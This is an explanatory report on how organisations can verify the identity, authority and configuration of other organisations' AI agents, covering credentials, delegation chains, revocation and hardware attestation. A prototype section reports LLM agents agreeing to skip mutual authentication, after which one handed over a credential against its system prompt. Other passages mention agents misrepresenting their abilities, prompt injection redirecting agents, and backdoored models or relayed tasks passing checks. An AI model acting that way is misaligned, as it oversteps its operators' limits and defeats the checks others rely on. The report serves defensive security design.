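# Verifying the provenance and attestation of AI agents across organisational boundaries

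## What must an organisation check when another organisation's agent makes a request?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software, instructions and tools that let it plan and act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes an agent's work as a loop in which it plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and repeats. Many organisations run agents on their own systems, and some agents now also order from, query or negotiate with other organisations. The receiving organisation must then decide whether to act on a request from software that it did not set up and cannot inspect. That decision depends on what evidence the agent's side can supply and how much of it the receiving organisation can check for itself.

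*When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) gives the example of a company that authorises its agent to renew a cloud service. The agent sends the order to the cloud supplier's software. The supplier sees a valid login and, afterwards, a change to its own resource. It does not see what the employee asked for, what limits the company placed on the agent, or whether something the agent read along the way altered the task. The company can send its log of the run, but the company also writes and keeps that log, and its account is what is in doubt. If the company withdraws the agent's authority an hour after the order, or its log disagrees with the supplier's, the supplier still has to decide whether to honour the renewal, put it on hold, reverse it or dispute it.

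A login helps with one of the supplier's questions, and only in part. The supplier has at least five:

- Who runs the agent? The login points to an account, and the supplier needs a company or person who will answer for the order.
- What may the agent do? Authority to renew one service for a year does not cover tripling its capacity.
- What is it running? The same account could drive a different model today, or the same model under rewritten instructions.
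- What has it done? The order may be the last of forty steps, and the step that went wrong may be the ninth.
- How does it behave? An agent with exactly the approved set-up can still misread a price list or follow an instruction that someone hid in a web page.

An organisation must make each check separately, because an agent that passes one may still fail another. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) treats identity, trust between organisations, the running model and prompt, and the attribution of actions as separate requirements. It points out that an agent's key and certificate stay the same when someone swaps its model or edits its instructions, so an identity check cannot detect either change. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the same gap from the receiving side. An organisation that accepts a customer's unregistered agent does not know who the customer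 is, whether the customer authorised the agent, how far that authority extends, or whether today's agent is the one the customer configured.

Older identity tools cover parts of this. Certificates like those that secure websites bind the names of machines and people to keys, and OAuth, a widely used login standard, lets an application act for a user. Nguyen and Husain accept both for their original purposes but argue that neither fits a caller that delegates work on its own and whose behaviour depends on the model and instructions it is running at that moment.

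### Terms

An agent's configuration is the specific model, instructions and tools it is running. For the renewal, this might be one version of a commercial model, a system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before any task) that caps the price, and a tool for placing orders. Provenance is the record of where those parts came from and what the agent has done. It would show, for example, who supplied the ordering tool and which pages the agent read before it ordered.

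An attestation is a signed statement about an agent that another party can check, such as "this agent may renew this service until 30 June". Here, the company is the issuer, which makes and signs the statement, and the supplier is the relying party, which must decide whether to act on it. These roles reverse when the supplier returns a signed receipt to the company.

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The company keeps the private key secret and gives out the public one. Signing software uses the private key and the text of the statement to produce a short value, the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature, and the check succeeds only if the matching private key signed exactly that text. If someone changes "one year" to "three years" in transit, the check fails.

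A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a standard function computes from a piece of data. With a good hash function, it is impractical to find a second text with the same value. The company can therefore give the supplier the hash of its system prompt in January, and the supplier can check that a prompt shown to it in June matches. Both sides must format the text identically, since a single extra space gives a different hash. In Nguyen and Husain's design, an agent's identifier is the hash of its public key, so nobody can simply pick an identifier, and a hash of the approved system prompt serves as the reference for later checks.

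### What a signature leaves open

Suppose the company signs its log of the renewal and sends it to the supplier. The log is authentic if it came from the company, and it has integrity if nobody has altered it since the company signed it. It is complete if it contains everything relevant to the order, and true if events happened as it records them. As long as the company's private key is safe, the signature supports authenticity and integrity. A hash supports only integrity, and only if the supplier checks it against a reference value that it has independent reason to trust.

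Neither tool can show that the log is complete or true. The log could leave out the web page that changed the order, or record an approval that no employee gave, and the signature would still pass. The two organisations may also interpret the same record differently. Li and Xia treat agreement on the meaning of fields as a separate check, and Reid and colleagues give the example of "authorised", a label that can have different operational meanings at the sending and receiving organisations.

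This makes "attestation" ambiguous. Reid and colleagues define it as a verifiable claim that a counterparty can use "without trusting the issuer on its word". Most signed statements do not meet that definition if it is read literally. Li and Xia warn that a valid signature does not prove that an event happened, and that a compromised system can put a valid signature on false evidence.

Reid and colleagues attach a similar warning to signed logs, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. They say a signature commits the signer to the record's accuracy but does not prove that the action took place. The commitment is still useful, because a company that signed a false log will find it hard to claim later that it sent a different one. But unless the supplier has other evidence, such as its own records or an independent examination, it has to rely on the issuer's word. The cautious reading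 of "attestation" is therefore safer, because the check establishes who made the statement but not whether it is true.

### How much governance the two sides share

What the supplier needs also depends on what it already shares with the company. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three levels by the minimum governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. If the company's renewal agent sends a request to the company's own IT department, the company can inspect both ends of the exchange. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, which they negotiate among themselves or take from a platform. For example, the cloud supplier could write an identity scheme, a log format and a dispute procedure into its contract. Open environments have no shared governing body. If an unknown agent arrives at the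 supplier's public sign-up page, Reid and colleagues advise assuming that it may be hostile, however cooperative it seems. Technical standards for agent credentials exist at this level, but Reid and colleagues found no widely trusted issuer, and the credentials are meaningless without one. Which type of governance applies depends on where an organisation chooses to deploy its agents, not on how capable they are.

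Li and Xia place the relevant boundary where authority over keys, policies and records passes from one party to another. Two separately governed divisions of one firm can therefore have a boundary between them, and a call from one program to another does not create one by itself.

In consultations with marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, Reid and colleagues found that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare as of mid-2026. Organisations had many agents but were not building systems of connected ones. The exceptions were coding agents that start helper agents, and office assistants that encounter each other in shared documents and calendars. This evidence is thin. Reid and colleagues thank ten people for advice on industry practice, describe their picture as a snapshot, and are referring to agents inside organisations.

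The supplier's problem is real despite this finding, because the renewal needs only one agent and an ordinary service at the other end. Agents already make requests of this kind. Reid and colleagues cite the firm Pactum, whose agents negotiate with Walmart's human suppliers, and Mastercard's Agent Pay, which since January 2026 has let some Australian bank customers authorise an agent to make purchases.

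### When outsiders need evidence they can check

Evidence for outsiders takes work to produce, and companies have reasons to keep their records to themselves, so it helps to know when a claim calls for it. Li and Xia propose a test with three conditions. They apply it to one specific claim at a time, never to a broad heading such as "identity", and the claim must meet all three:

1. Its validity depends on evidence or authority that more than one organisation controls.
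2. At least one party must check it or act on it without letting the party that produced it control both the claim and the proof.
3. Checking it, or settling a dispute over it, must remain possible after a revocation, a failure or a conflict between records.

When a company's agent orders the renewal of a service, the supplier must check that the agent had authority to renew that service, for that task, at the time of the order. The company controls the delegation, which is its grant of limited authority to the agent, while the supplier controls access to the service and the record of what its own systems did. Because the supplier has to act on the claim of authority, it cannot rely on the company's word alone. It must also be able to find out what was valid when the order arrived, even if the company revokes the delegation an hour later or somebody resends an old request. A login alone is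 not enough for this. The supplier needs a statement that ties the authority to an issuer, an intended recipient, a resource, a time and a request number, and it needs somewhere to look up revocations and lodge a challenge.

The company may ask internally whether its own spending policy allowed the agent to place the order. The company wrote the policy, made the decision and keeps the log. No other organisation controls any of the evidence, so the claim fails the test, and an internal record of the decision and the policy version is enough. If an outside certifier later wants to rely on that decision, Li and Xia would treat the certifier's question as a new claim and apply the test again.

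A claim that passes the test needs formats and rules that an outsider can use. Passing does not show that the claim is true or that anyone must set up a central service. Li and Xia, who work at a China Mobile AI subsidiary, derived the test by argument from earlier research. They did not have independent analysts try it, so it is unknown whether two people would sort the same claims in the same way.

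### Early proposals for agent IDs and certificates

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which predates the test, proposed that an agent carry evidence in an ID made of a unique identifier and attributes such as safety certifications, past incidents or the developer's documentation. Each ID belongs to an instance, roughly one user's session with a system. Two sessions of the same product can behave differently because their users instruct them differently or because an attacker has hijacked one of them. The cloud supplier could use these IDs to block one hijacked session without blocking the company's other sessions.

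To trust an ID, the supplier needs to know that it wasn't altered in transit, that the named author really created it, and that it belongs to the agent now calling. The supplier also has to trust the author. Chan and colleagues match each technical requirement to an attack. Encrypted connections address alteration in transit, and signatures address forgery in somebody else's name. The third attack is attaching a genuine ID to a different agent, and Chan and colleagues suggest countering it by borrowing methods that bind origin information to digital content.

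These checks don't establish whether an ID's author can be trusted or whether the ID is accurate, since the author may have made a mistake or let the information go out of date. The paper gives the example of OpenAI, which by April 2024 had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's published documentation. It recommends only limited experiments with IDs, chiefly where agents move money or contact people, and says services should remain open to agents without IDs.

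*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates identity binding from certification. Identity binding confirms a legal identity and links it to the agent, though not necessarily in public. Certification involves making, checking and revoking claims about the agent, such as which tools it can access, how much autonomy it has, or how it handles sensitive data. The agent's ID can include both the identity link and the certified claims. Existing access tokens are not enough because each works for only one service. The supplier's token cannot link the renewal agent to its activity elsewhere or to helper agents it started.

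Certificates can answer some of the supplier's five questions better than others. Chan and colleagues argue that a certificate should claim only what someone can feasibly know, and they doubt that anyone can usefully bound the chance that an agent will ever break a safety rule. Behaviour is therefore the hardest of the five to certify. On identity, *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) proposes that agents identify themselves and the people or organisations behind them. To protect privacy, an agent could by default show that it is authorised without naming the individual who authorised it.

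*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found patchy adoption of identification practices among 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025. The survey relied on public documents and correspondence with developers, so it could have missed undocumented practices. For 21 of the 30, it found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. Seven published stable identifiers and network address ranges that websites could use to recognise them, and six supported A2A, a protocol from Google for messages between agents. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

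## Who runs the agent, and what was it authorised to do?

A valid signature on the renewal order shows the supplier which key signed it. Anyone can generate a key and put a company's name beside it, so the supplier also needs evidence that the key belongs to the company. Organisations can exchange the keys of their certificate authorities, or they can give each agent its own identifier and have third parties sign credentials about it. Either method can identify the operator, but the supplier must also find out what the operator authorised and whether that authority is still in force.

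### Exchanging the keys of certificate authorities

A certificate authority is a service that signs certificates. In certificate federation, each organisation runs an authority for its own agents and tells its partners which key that authority uses. The cloud renewal would go as follows:

1. The company gives the supplier its authority's public key, perhaps when they sign their contract. The supplier records that this key may vouch for the company's agents and nobody else's.
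2. When the renewal agent starts, its software generates a key pair. The company's authority checks that the request comes from the right program on the right machine, then signs a certificate containing the agent's name, its public key and an expiry time.
3. The agent presents the certificate. The supplier checks the signature against the authority key it recorded, then checks the name and the expiry time.
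4. The supplier sends a random number, and the agent signs it with its private key. This shows that the caller holds the key and has not merely copied the certificate.
5. The supplier applies its own rules about what this agent may do.

Anyone who stole the company's authority key could impersonate any of the company's agents, but could not use the key to vouch for another customer's agents because of the restriction in step 1.

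*A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) requires proof of key possession and recommends credentials that last hours or days. Under this framework, one organisation's credentials are not valid at another until the two have explicitly arranged it. The arrangement can be simple. In *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (Rodriguez, 2026), each organisation publishes its keys at a fixed address on its own website, and a supplier that has stored those keys can check an agent's token without contacting the agent's organisation. The keys vouch only for that organisation's own agents, and accepting one organisation does not mean accepting the organisations it accepts. The scheme depends heavily on the website's security, because whoever controls the site can replace the keys. Rodriguez tested the naming and lookup of agents, including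 a simulation with 10,000 registrations, but did not test resistance to impersonation.

Much of the technology already exists. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running software, automates the second step. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, reviewed ten standards and guidance documents and rated only one entry, SPIFFE and its companion work at the internet standards body, as ready for production. They add that such a certificate authenticates the program on the connection but does not guarantee what that program will do next.

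Federation works best between organisations that already deal with each other. If ten organisations all want to recognise each other's agents, they need 45 pairwise exchanges, and a hundred need 4,950. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026), a draft with co-authors at Anthropic and OpenAI, reduces the work per agent. A service decides once to trust the identity provider of a platform that hosts agents. It then applies its own access policy to any agent the provider identifies, including one it has never seen. The draft covers only agents acting on their own behalf and leaves authority from a user to other mechanisms.

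### Decentralised identifiers and credentials

A decentralised identifier (DID) is an identifier that its owner creates without a registrar. Looking it up returns a public document with the owner's current keys. Many designs keep these documents on a distributed ledger, a record that several parties maintain so that no single party can rewrite it unnoticed. The owner can replace a key by updating the document, without asking a certificate authority for a new certificate.

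The document contains no facts about who the owner is, as Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, point out. By itself a DID can show the supplier that today's caller holds the same identifier as last week's. Credentials supply the rest:

1. The company creates a DID for its agent and records the agent's public key on the ledger.
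2. An issuer, such as a business registry, checks that the company operates the agent and signs a credential about that DID. The agent stores it.
3. When the agent calls, the supplier sends a random number.
4. The agent returns the credential and the number together, signed with its own key.
5. The supplier looks up the agent's DID and checks this signature, then looks up the issuer's DID and checks the credential. It also confirms that the issuer is on its list of accepted issuers, that the credential concerns this agent and that it has not expired.

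The agent chooses which credentials to show, and some formats let it hide individual fields. The supplier doesn't need any earlier contact with the company, but it must accept the issuer. With decentralised identifiers, the supplier therefore keeps a list of issuers instead of a list of partner organisations, and someone must still judge whether to trust those issuers.

Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin built a prototype with two separate domains, each with two agents running on OpenAI models. The domains used different agent software, as two real organisations might. In each domain, one agent issued credentials to the other, and the two recipients then authenticated each other across the boundary through A2A, the protocol for messages between agents. A public test ledger run by the Province of British Columbia held the keys.

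Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues put the language models in charge of the procedure. Ordinary software created and checked the signatures, but a system prompt described the sequence of steps, and each model chose which tools to call, when to call them, and whether to proceed. The researchers ran the procedure inside each domain 100 times per model and the exchange across domains 10 times per model. Agents using GPT-4.1 succeeded nearly every time across domains and inside one of the two domains, but few of their runs finished inside the other, even though the prompts were largely identical.

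Some agents asked again for data they had already received. Others authenticated each other and then waited indefinitely, or disagreed about which step they had reached. In several runs, a model misspelled an attribute or dropped a required field while passing a credential along, which invalidated the signature. These credential errors were inconvenient but safe, because the check rejected the damaged credentials.

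One run failed unsafely even though nobody had broken the cryptography. An agent failed to authenticate, and the two agents agreed that checking only one side was good enough. The issuing agent then handed over a credential, against the instructions in its system prompt.

Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues warn against concluding from one implementation that language models can never run such procedures. Ten runs per model across domains is also a small sample, and newer models probably copy credentials more accurately. But a fixed program that stops after a failed check does not depend on the quality of the model. The Berlin group plans to move credential handling into such a program and leave the model to start conversations, decide what to share and interpret claims in ordinary language. That would also save time, because the models needed many calls for a few steps, while ledger lookups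 and tool execution took under 1% of each run.

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed software to check signatures and issuers. Each agent has two key pairs. One can change the public identity document and the other is for daily signing, so a thief who steals the daily key cannot take over the identity. To test the agent's current state, which an old credential cannot show, the verifier sets a deadline for a small task, such as summarising a text, fetching the date and computing a hash. It can then compare hashes of the conversation so far to detect whether the other agent has lost track of it.

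Across 100 registrations on an Ethereum test network, registration took 15.37 seconds on average and would have cost about $0.88 at the main network's average prices. A complete check took about 13.5 seconds. The identity check took roughly 6.5 seconds, mostly spent waiting for the blockchain, the test task took about as long, and the conversation hash took under one second. That delay is tolerable for an annual renewal but not for a service that must answer each request in milliseconds. The time stayed stable as Xu and colleagues increased the number of pairs from 1 to 50, which is still far from the "millions of AI agents" they aim to manage.

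The security argument is a mathematical proof that assumes honest operators and issuers, and it defines readiness by what the other side can observe. An agent can therefore pass by secretly forwarding the test task to a different system, if the answer arrives in time. It can also hash a saved copy of the conversation while its model works from something else. The tests show that the key holder can produce the right responses, which is useful to know before assigning a task, but they do not identify the model that produced them.

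### Passing authority from one agent to another

A supplier that knows the company runs the agent still has to establish that the company wanted this order. Many people skip the problem by giving an agent their own password or access token. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards agency NIST, warns that this lets the agent impersonate the user and leaves nobody clearly accountable. King and colleagues require credentials to identify both the agent and the person or organisation it acts for.

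A delegation does this with a signed grant. It contains the task, the audience (the party that may accept the grant), the limits, the expiry time and any permission to pass authority on. Suppose the company's renewal agent hands the purchase to an agent at an outside procurement firm, which in turn starts a helper to place the order:

| Term | Company to renewal agent | Renewal agent to procurement agent | Procurement agent to ordering agent |
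|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew the storage service for up to three years | Renew it for one year | Submit one order for a one-year renewal |
| Audience | Supplier's sales and ordering systems | Supplier's sales and ordering systems | Supplier's ordering system |
| Spending limit | $12,000 | $10,000 | $9,600 |
| Expiry | 30 June | 15 June | 10 June, 3 pm |
| Further hand-overs | Two | One | None |

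The supplier checks the company's grant to the renewal agent with a company key it already accepts. That grant contains the renewal agent's public key, which the supplier uses to check the grant to the procurement agent. The supplier then uses the procurement agent's key to check the grant to the ordering agent. The ordering agent proves that it holds its key by signing a random number.

The supplier also compares the terms of the grants, because an agent can validly sign a grant that exceeds its own authority. If the procurement agent had written $15,000 into the final grant, its signature would pass, but the grant would exceed the $10,000 limit that the agent itself received. A three-year order for $9,000 would also fail, because the renewal agent passed on authority for only one year, even though the company's original grant allowed three.

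Unless the grant hides the amount, showing the supplier the whole chain reveals that the company was prepared to spend $12,000, which weakens the company's position in the next negotiation. King and colleagues describe an alternative in which a gateway checks the chain and exchanges the company's token for a new one that works only in the supplier's domain. The supplier then sees less, but relies on the gateway to have checked the chain properly.

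*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) gives the rule for narrowing as four conditions on a parent grant *p* and a child grant *c*:

- Perm(*c*) ⊆ Perm(*p*): the child's permitted actions lie within the parent's.
- Scope(*c*) ⊆ Scope(*p*): the same holds for the resources they cover.
- Budget(*c*) ≤ Remaining budget(*p*).
- End time(*c*) ≤ End time(*p*).

Software can compare budgets and times directly, but it needs an agreed vocabulary to compare tasks. For example, it needs a rule to establish that permission to read one customer's case is narrower than permission to read all support records. *Bounded Agents* (2026) therefore has the surrounding infrastructure, rather than the agent, compute each new scope as the overlap between the permissions the previous party held and those the next agent's role allows. It also sets ceilings on the chain's length, the number of irreversible actions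 and the computing cost, and none of these ceilings can rise along the chain.

Several helper agents can together exceed a limit that each one respects. With $10,000 to spend, the procurement agent could authorise two helpers to spend $6,000 each. *Provable Authority* (2026) works through a similar case, in which two payment proposals of $4,000 arrive at once and only $5,000 of the monthly allowance remains. The system has to reserve money for one before it considers the other. A supplier cannot tell from the grants alone whether the shared limit has been reached, because it does not see what the other helper is spending elsewhere. The company, or a service that both sides accept, must keep the running total.

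In another case from *Provable Authority*, an agent proposes paying $50,000 to a new vendor, far above its limit. Two people must approve that exact payment. Their approval leaves the agent's standing limits unchanged, so it cannot cite the exception in its next proposal.

According to Otsuka and colleagues, OAuth handles a single hand-over well but has no standard way to verify a longer chain. They regard this as the central gap in holding agents accountable.

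### When authority changes after the grant

Reid and colleagues illustrate the danger of checking an agent's authorisation only once. A company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days. Partway through, the person responsible realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. The agent read its limit at the start and does not check it again, so it closes a deal with the seller's agent for more than $10,000. The company's only recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

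If the agent had carried a signed grant for $20,000, the seller's checks would have passed, because the signature would have been genuine, the grant unexpired and the price within the limit. Reid and colleagues recommend that the agent confirm its authority immediately before committing, and that the marketplace provide a cooling-off period. The first remedy relies on the buyer's agent to make that check. A seller that wants its own assurance can check the grant's current status with the company's systems before accepting.

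A supplier can check a signed token without contacting the company, but it may then accept one that the company has just withdrawn. A short expiry limits the damage, since a grant that lasts ten minutes can be out of date for at most ten minutes. Asking the company each time shortens the delay further, but the supplier must then decide what to do when the company's server does not respond. In the AOS design, each grant specifies the longest acceptable delay before a revocation takes effect, and the design recommends both short lifetimes and online checks for high-risk actions. In a chain of grants, the supplier has to check every one. If the company withdraws the renewal agent's authority on 9 June, the supplier should also reject the ordering agent's unexpired grant.

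*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) lists two changes that matter besides revocation: another agent may already have spent the money, or an earlier attempt at the same order may have succeeded. If the connection drops and the ordering agent tries again, a supplier that treats the second message as new will renew the service twice. Each order therefore needs a number that stays the same across attempts, and the record should include the version of the grant that authorised the order.

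The agent itself may also change. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), a grant includes a fixed ceiling and a list of changes to the agent that do not invalidate the grant. A monitor permits only actions that fall within both the agent's authority and the ceiling. It also suspends the grant when it detects a change outside the list, even if the agent's next action would fall within the ceiling. Swapping the renewal agent's model could therefore stop a $9,600 order that every other check would allow.

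### Stolen tokens and fake accounts

Many agents today carry bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. In August 2025 attackers exploited this with tokens from Drift, an AI chat tool that Salesloft sold to sales teams. Companies had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, which hold customer records and support cases. According to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2025), the attackers used stolen OAuth tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to export data from numerous companies. They searched the data for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens.

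Salesforce's systems received valid tokens and treated the attackers' requests as coming from Drift, so the attackers did not need a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. NIST recommends short-lived tokens that have narrow permissions and work at only one service. It also recommends binding each token to a key that the caller must use to sign its requests. That binding would have stopped a thief who copied only the token, but not one who also took the key, so the key needs separate protection. Narrower permissions would have reduced how much data each token could export.

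Fake accounts can mislead a service without any theft. If an agent opened several accounts under invented names on a public website, each would pass the login check, but the names would reveal little about who or what was behind them.

### Standards and deployment in late 2026

Organisations can already use OAuth, SPIFFE and ordinary certificates without an agent-specific standard. A2A adds agent cards, which describe an agent's skills and how to reach it, and lets publishers sign them. Otsuka and colleagues note that the signature protects only the card's integrity and that A2A leaves decisions about identity and authority to other protocols. A signed card can also contain false claims. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis by the security firm Trustwave in which a malicious agent exaggerated its abilities on its card to win tasks from honest agents.

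Most agent-specific rules are still drafts. Anyone may submit a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. The framework by King and colleagues was an individual submission with an expiry date of 16 September 2026, and Campbell's draft has no formal standing either. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) has got further. It sets out best practices that build on OAuth and existing methods for identifying software. The IETF lists it as adopted by a working group, which means the group has agreed to develop it but has not approved it as a standard.

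Related discussions are at an earlier stage. Slides from the IETF's 126th meeting included the question of whether to form a group on agent protocols at all. In *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, Flanagan (2026) reports that the OAuth group used its September meetings to examine whether some of its long-standing assumptions still hold for agents. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that by the 127th meeting participants were also discussing how to trace delegation. Flanagan asks what identifying an agent means for the people it acts for, a question that full delegation chains make harder to avoid.

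NIST has so far produced questions and advice. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asking, among other things, whether an agent's identity should last for one task or longer. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and NIST plans a project to demonstrate working methods. The NCCoE is still soliciting comments on the project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. A second post of advice, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October.

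Two other efforts focus on organisational identity and delegation. One is KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System), a framework that uses decentralised identifiers and signed credentials. The identity company Vouched donated it to the Decentralized Identity Foundation in March 2026, and the foundation gave it its current name. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes three levels of conformance. The lowest accepts existing login identifiers, and support for revocation begins at the second, so a supplier should ask which level an agent meets. Early demonstrations have included purchases for consumers, and a task force is still refining the specification and building prototypes.

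The foundation GLEIF oversees a global register of Legal Entity Identifiers (LEIs) for companies and other legal entities. It also offers a digitally signed version of the identifier, the verifiable LEI, which could connect an agent's key to a registered company. A DID alone does not make that connection. McConvey (2026), in *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent*, reports on a GLEIF paper that proposes the verifiable LEI as a basis for payments by agents.

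Few measurements of deployment exist. At the end of 2025, the AI Agent Index found that one of the 30 agents it covered signed its requests, but it included only well-known products. In a survey of organisations cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 21.9% treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys. An agent on a shared key cannot give an outside supplier evidence that distinguishes it from the other programs using that key.

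## Which model, instructions and tools is it running?

The company can show that the renewal agent is its own and that it authorised the order, but it may have changed the agent's model or instructions since the supplier last dealt with the agent. To check the configuration, the supplier can ask for a signed report from the agent's hardware, or someone can test the outputs for signs of a different model. A hardware report is stronger evidence, but it covers only the machine that produced it. Output tests also work on machines that can't produce such a report, but they give only a probability and can raise false alarms.

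### Remote attestation step by step

Remote attestation relies on an enclave, a hardware-protected area whose contents the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. An enclave may hold a single program, as with Intel's SGX, or a whole virtual machine, as with Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. The chip also has a private signing key that the owner should be unable to extract. If the company runs its renewal agent in an enclave, the check goes as follows:

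1. The supplier sends a fresh random number, so that the company cannot reuse an old report.
2. The chip has already hashed the first software that the enclave loaded, and each piece of software has hashed the next before starting it. These hashes are called measurements.
3. The chip signs a report containing the measurements, the random number, the version of its own firmware and the hash of a public key that the enclave has just created.
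4. A verifier checks the signature against a certificate from the chip maker, checks the random number, and rejects firmware with known flaws. It then compares the measurements with a list of approved values.
5. The verifier signs its finding, and the supplier decides whether that is good enough for this order.
6. The supplier opens an encrypted connection with the public key from the report. Without this step, the company could forward a genuine report from one machine and send the order from another.

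RFC 9334, the architecture for remote attestation that the IETF published in 2023, names the roles. The supplier has to trust something different about each:

| Role | In the renewal | What the supplier must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The company's server and its chip | The chip measures correctly and keeps its key secret |
| Endorser | The chip maker | It certifies only the keys of genuine chips, and reports flaws |
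| Reference value provider | Whoever publishes the approved hashes | The hashes belong to software that someone has examined |
| Verifier | A checking service, or the supplier itself | It applies the checks correctly and does not answer to the company |
| Relying party | The supplier | Its own rules for accepting a result |

The company can instead send its report to the verifier and forward the signed result to the supplier. The supplier then learns less about the company's software but depends more on the verifier. Either way, the supplier depends on the chip maker, because if the chip maker certified a false key, every later check would pass.

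A match shows the supplier which software loaded, but not whether that software is safe. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of enclaves for agents, points out that a model trained on poisoned data, or code with a backdoor, attests correctly if the damage happened before the measurement. An operator may also be able to restore an old snapshot of the agent's memory while the report remains valid, unless the system separately tracks which state is the latest.

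Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), whose memory an ordinary enclave does not protect. Nvidia's H100 has a confidential mode with its own attestation that works with an enclave on the main processor. Forough and colleagues cite benchmarks in which this mode reduced throughput by 4–8%. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a small Llama model on one H100 in this mode and lost under 3% of throughput with 64 simultaneous requests, but about 15% with one request at a time. The loss of speed is therefore a weak reason for a busy service to refuse attestation.

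### The hosted-model gap

Many agents call a model in another company's data centre. The renewal agent might be a small program on the company's server that sends each decision to a commercial model. Running that program in an enclave can show the supplier which software sends the requests and which model name they specify, but not which model responds. Similarly, if the ordering tool runs on somebody else's machine, the tool's owner can rewrite it without changing any measurement in the company's enclave.

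The company can hash the system prompt when the agent starts, but the hash doesn't cover new instructions that the agent may later read in messages, documents or web pages. Forough and colleagues note that a language model decides which tools to call based on the text it is given. A malicious document can therefore redirect the agent without changing any of the measurements.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes separating what an agent can do from what it reads. A certificate fixes the model, tools and permissions, which rarely change, and any change to them requires a new authorisation. The conversation changes constantly, so it goes into a signed record instead. If the renewal agent acquired a web browser, its certificate would become invalid, whereas a new message from an employee would only add an entry to the record. Zhou's certificate has no separate field for the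 system prompt, so a supplier that cares about standing instructions would also need the prompt hash from Nguyen and Husain's design.

To cover the whole configuration, the supplier would need several statements beyond the company's own report:

- The model's host would attest its serving software, its GPU and a hash of the model's weights, and tie that report to the connection the agent uses.
- The model's developer would sign a statement that this hash belongs to the named version. The supplier cannot compute the hash of secret weights for itself.
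- Each tool's operator would attest the software behind the tool.
- The agent's enclave would sign a fresh statement for the order, covering the current instructions, the tool list, the input and the result.

The first two depend on companies that have no contract with the supplier. Cai and colleagues add that outsiders can learn little from a host's report unless the serving software is open source or they have some other way to interpret its measurements. According to Zhou, most commercial model services did not offer the necessary hardware as of March 2026.

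A supplier that has all the reports must still combine them. Suppose the company's enclave has checked the procurement firm's enclave, which has checked the model host's. Forough and colleagues found no enclave technology that natively lets the supplier rely on the last check because it trusts the first. The supplier would need to know what each party checked, when, and whether anyone has since withdrawn an approval.

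Zhou proves that if one agent in such a chain can't be verified, proofs from later agents can't close the gap. If nobody can verify the procurement agent's computation, it may have run any model. The ordering agent after it can prove that it processed its input faithfully, but that input may have come from the wrong model. Closing the gap requires a separate check at that point, such as a person reviewing the order.

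### Binding the parts into one identity

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system from the Technical University of Munich and INESC-ID in Lisbon that runs the model and the agents inside the same protected machine. Omega uses AMD's SEV-SNP and an Nvidia H100. It treats the base model, the agent's code, the tools and any adapters (small sets of extra weights that specialise a model) as untrusted until it has measured them, then combines the measurements into one identity for the agent.

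In Omega, the user first sends a random number and receives a report on the platform. That report includes the hash of the GPU's own report, which ties the two processors together, and the hash of a key for the encrypted connection. When the user submits a task, Omega fetches and measures the model, adapters, agent code and policy. After the task, it signs a second report that adds the hashes of the input, the user's policy and the result. Omega reuses earlier measurements because hashing a large model for every request would be slow.

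In Bodea and colleagues' tests, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Attesting the input and output added about 0.2 seconds. A first request would therefore wait around 25 seconds, and later ones much less if the system reuses its measurements. That delay would suit an annual renewal, but perhaps not an agent that runs only for one brief task.

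Leaving out measurement time, Omega was 36% slower on average than ordinary containers and 7% slower than ordinary virtual machines. It took 5–20% less time per turn than giving each agent a separate enclave. These results come from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on web tasks. Delays could be longer or shorter with larger models, which take more time both to hash and to answer.

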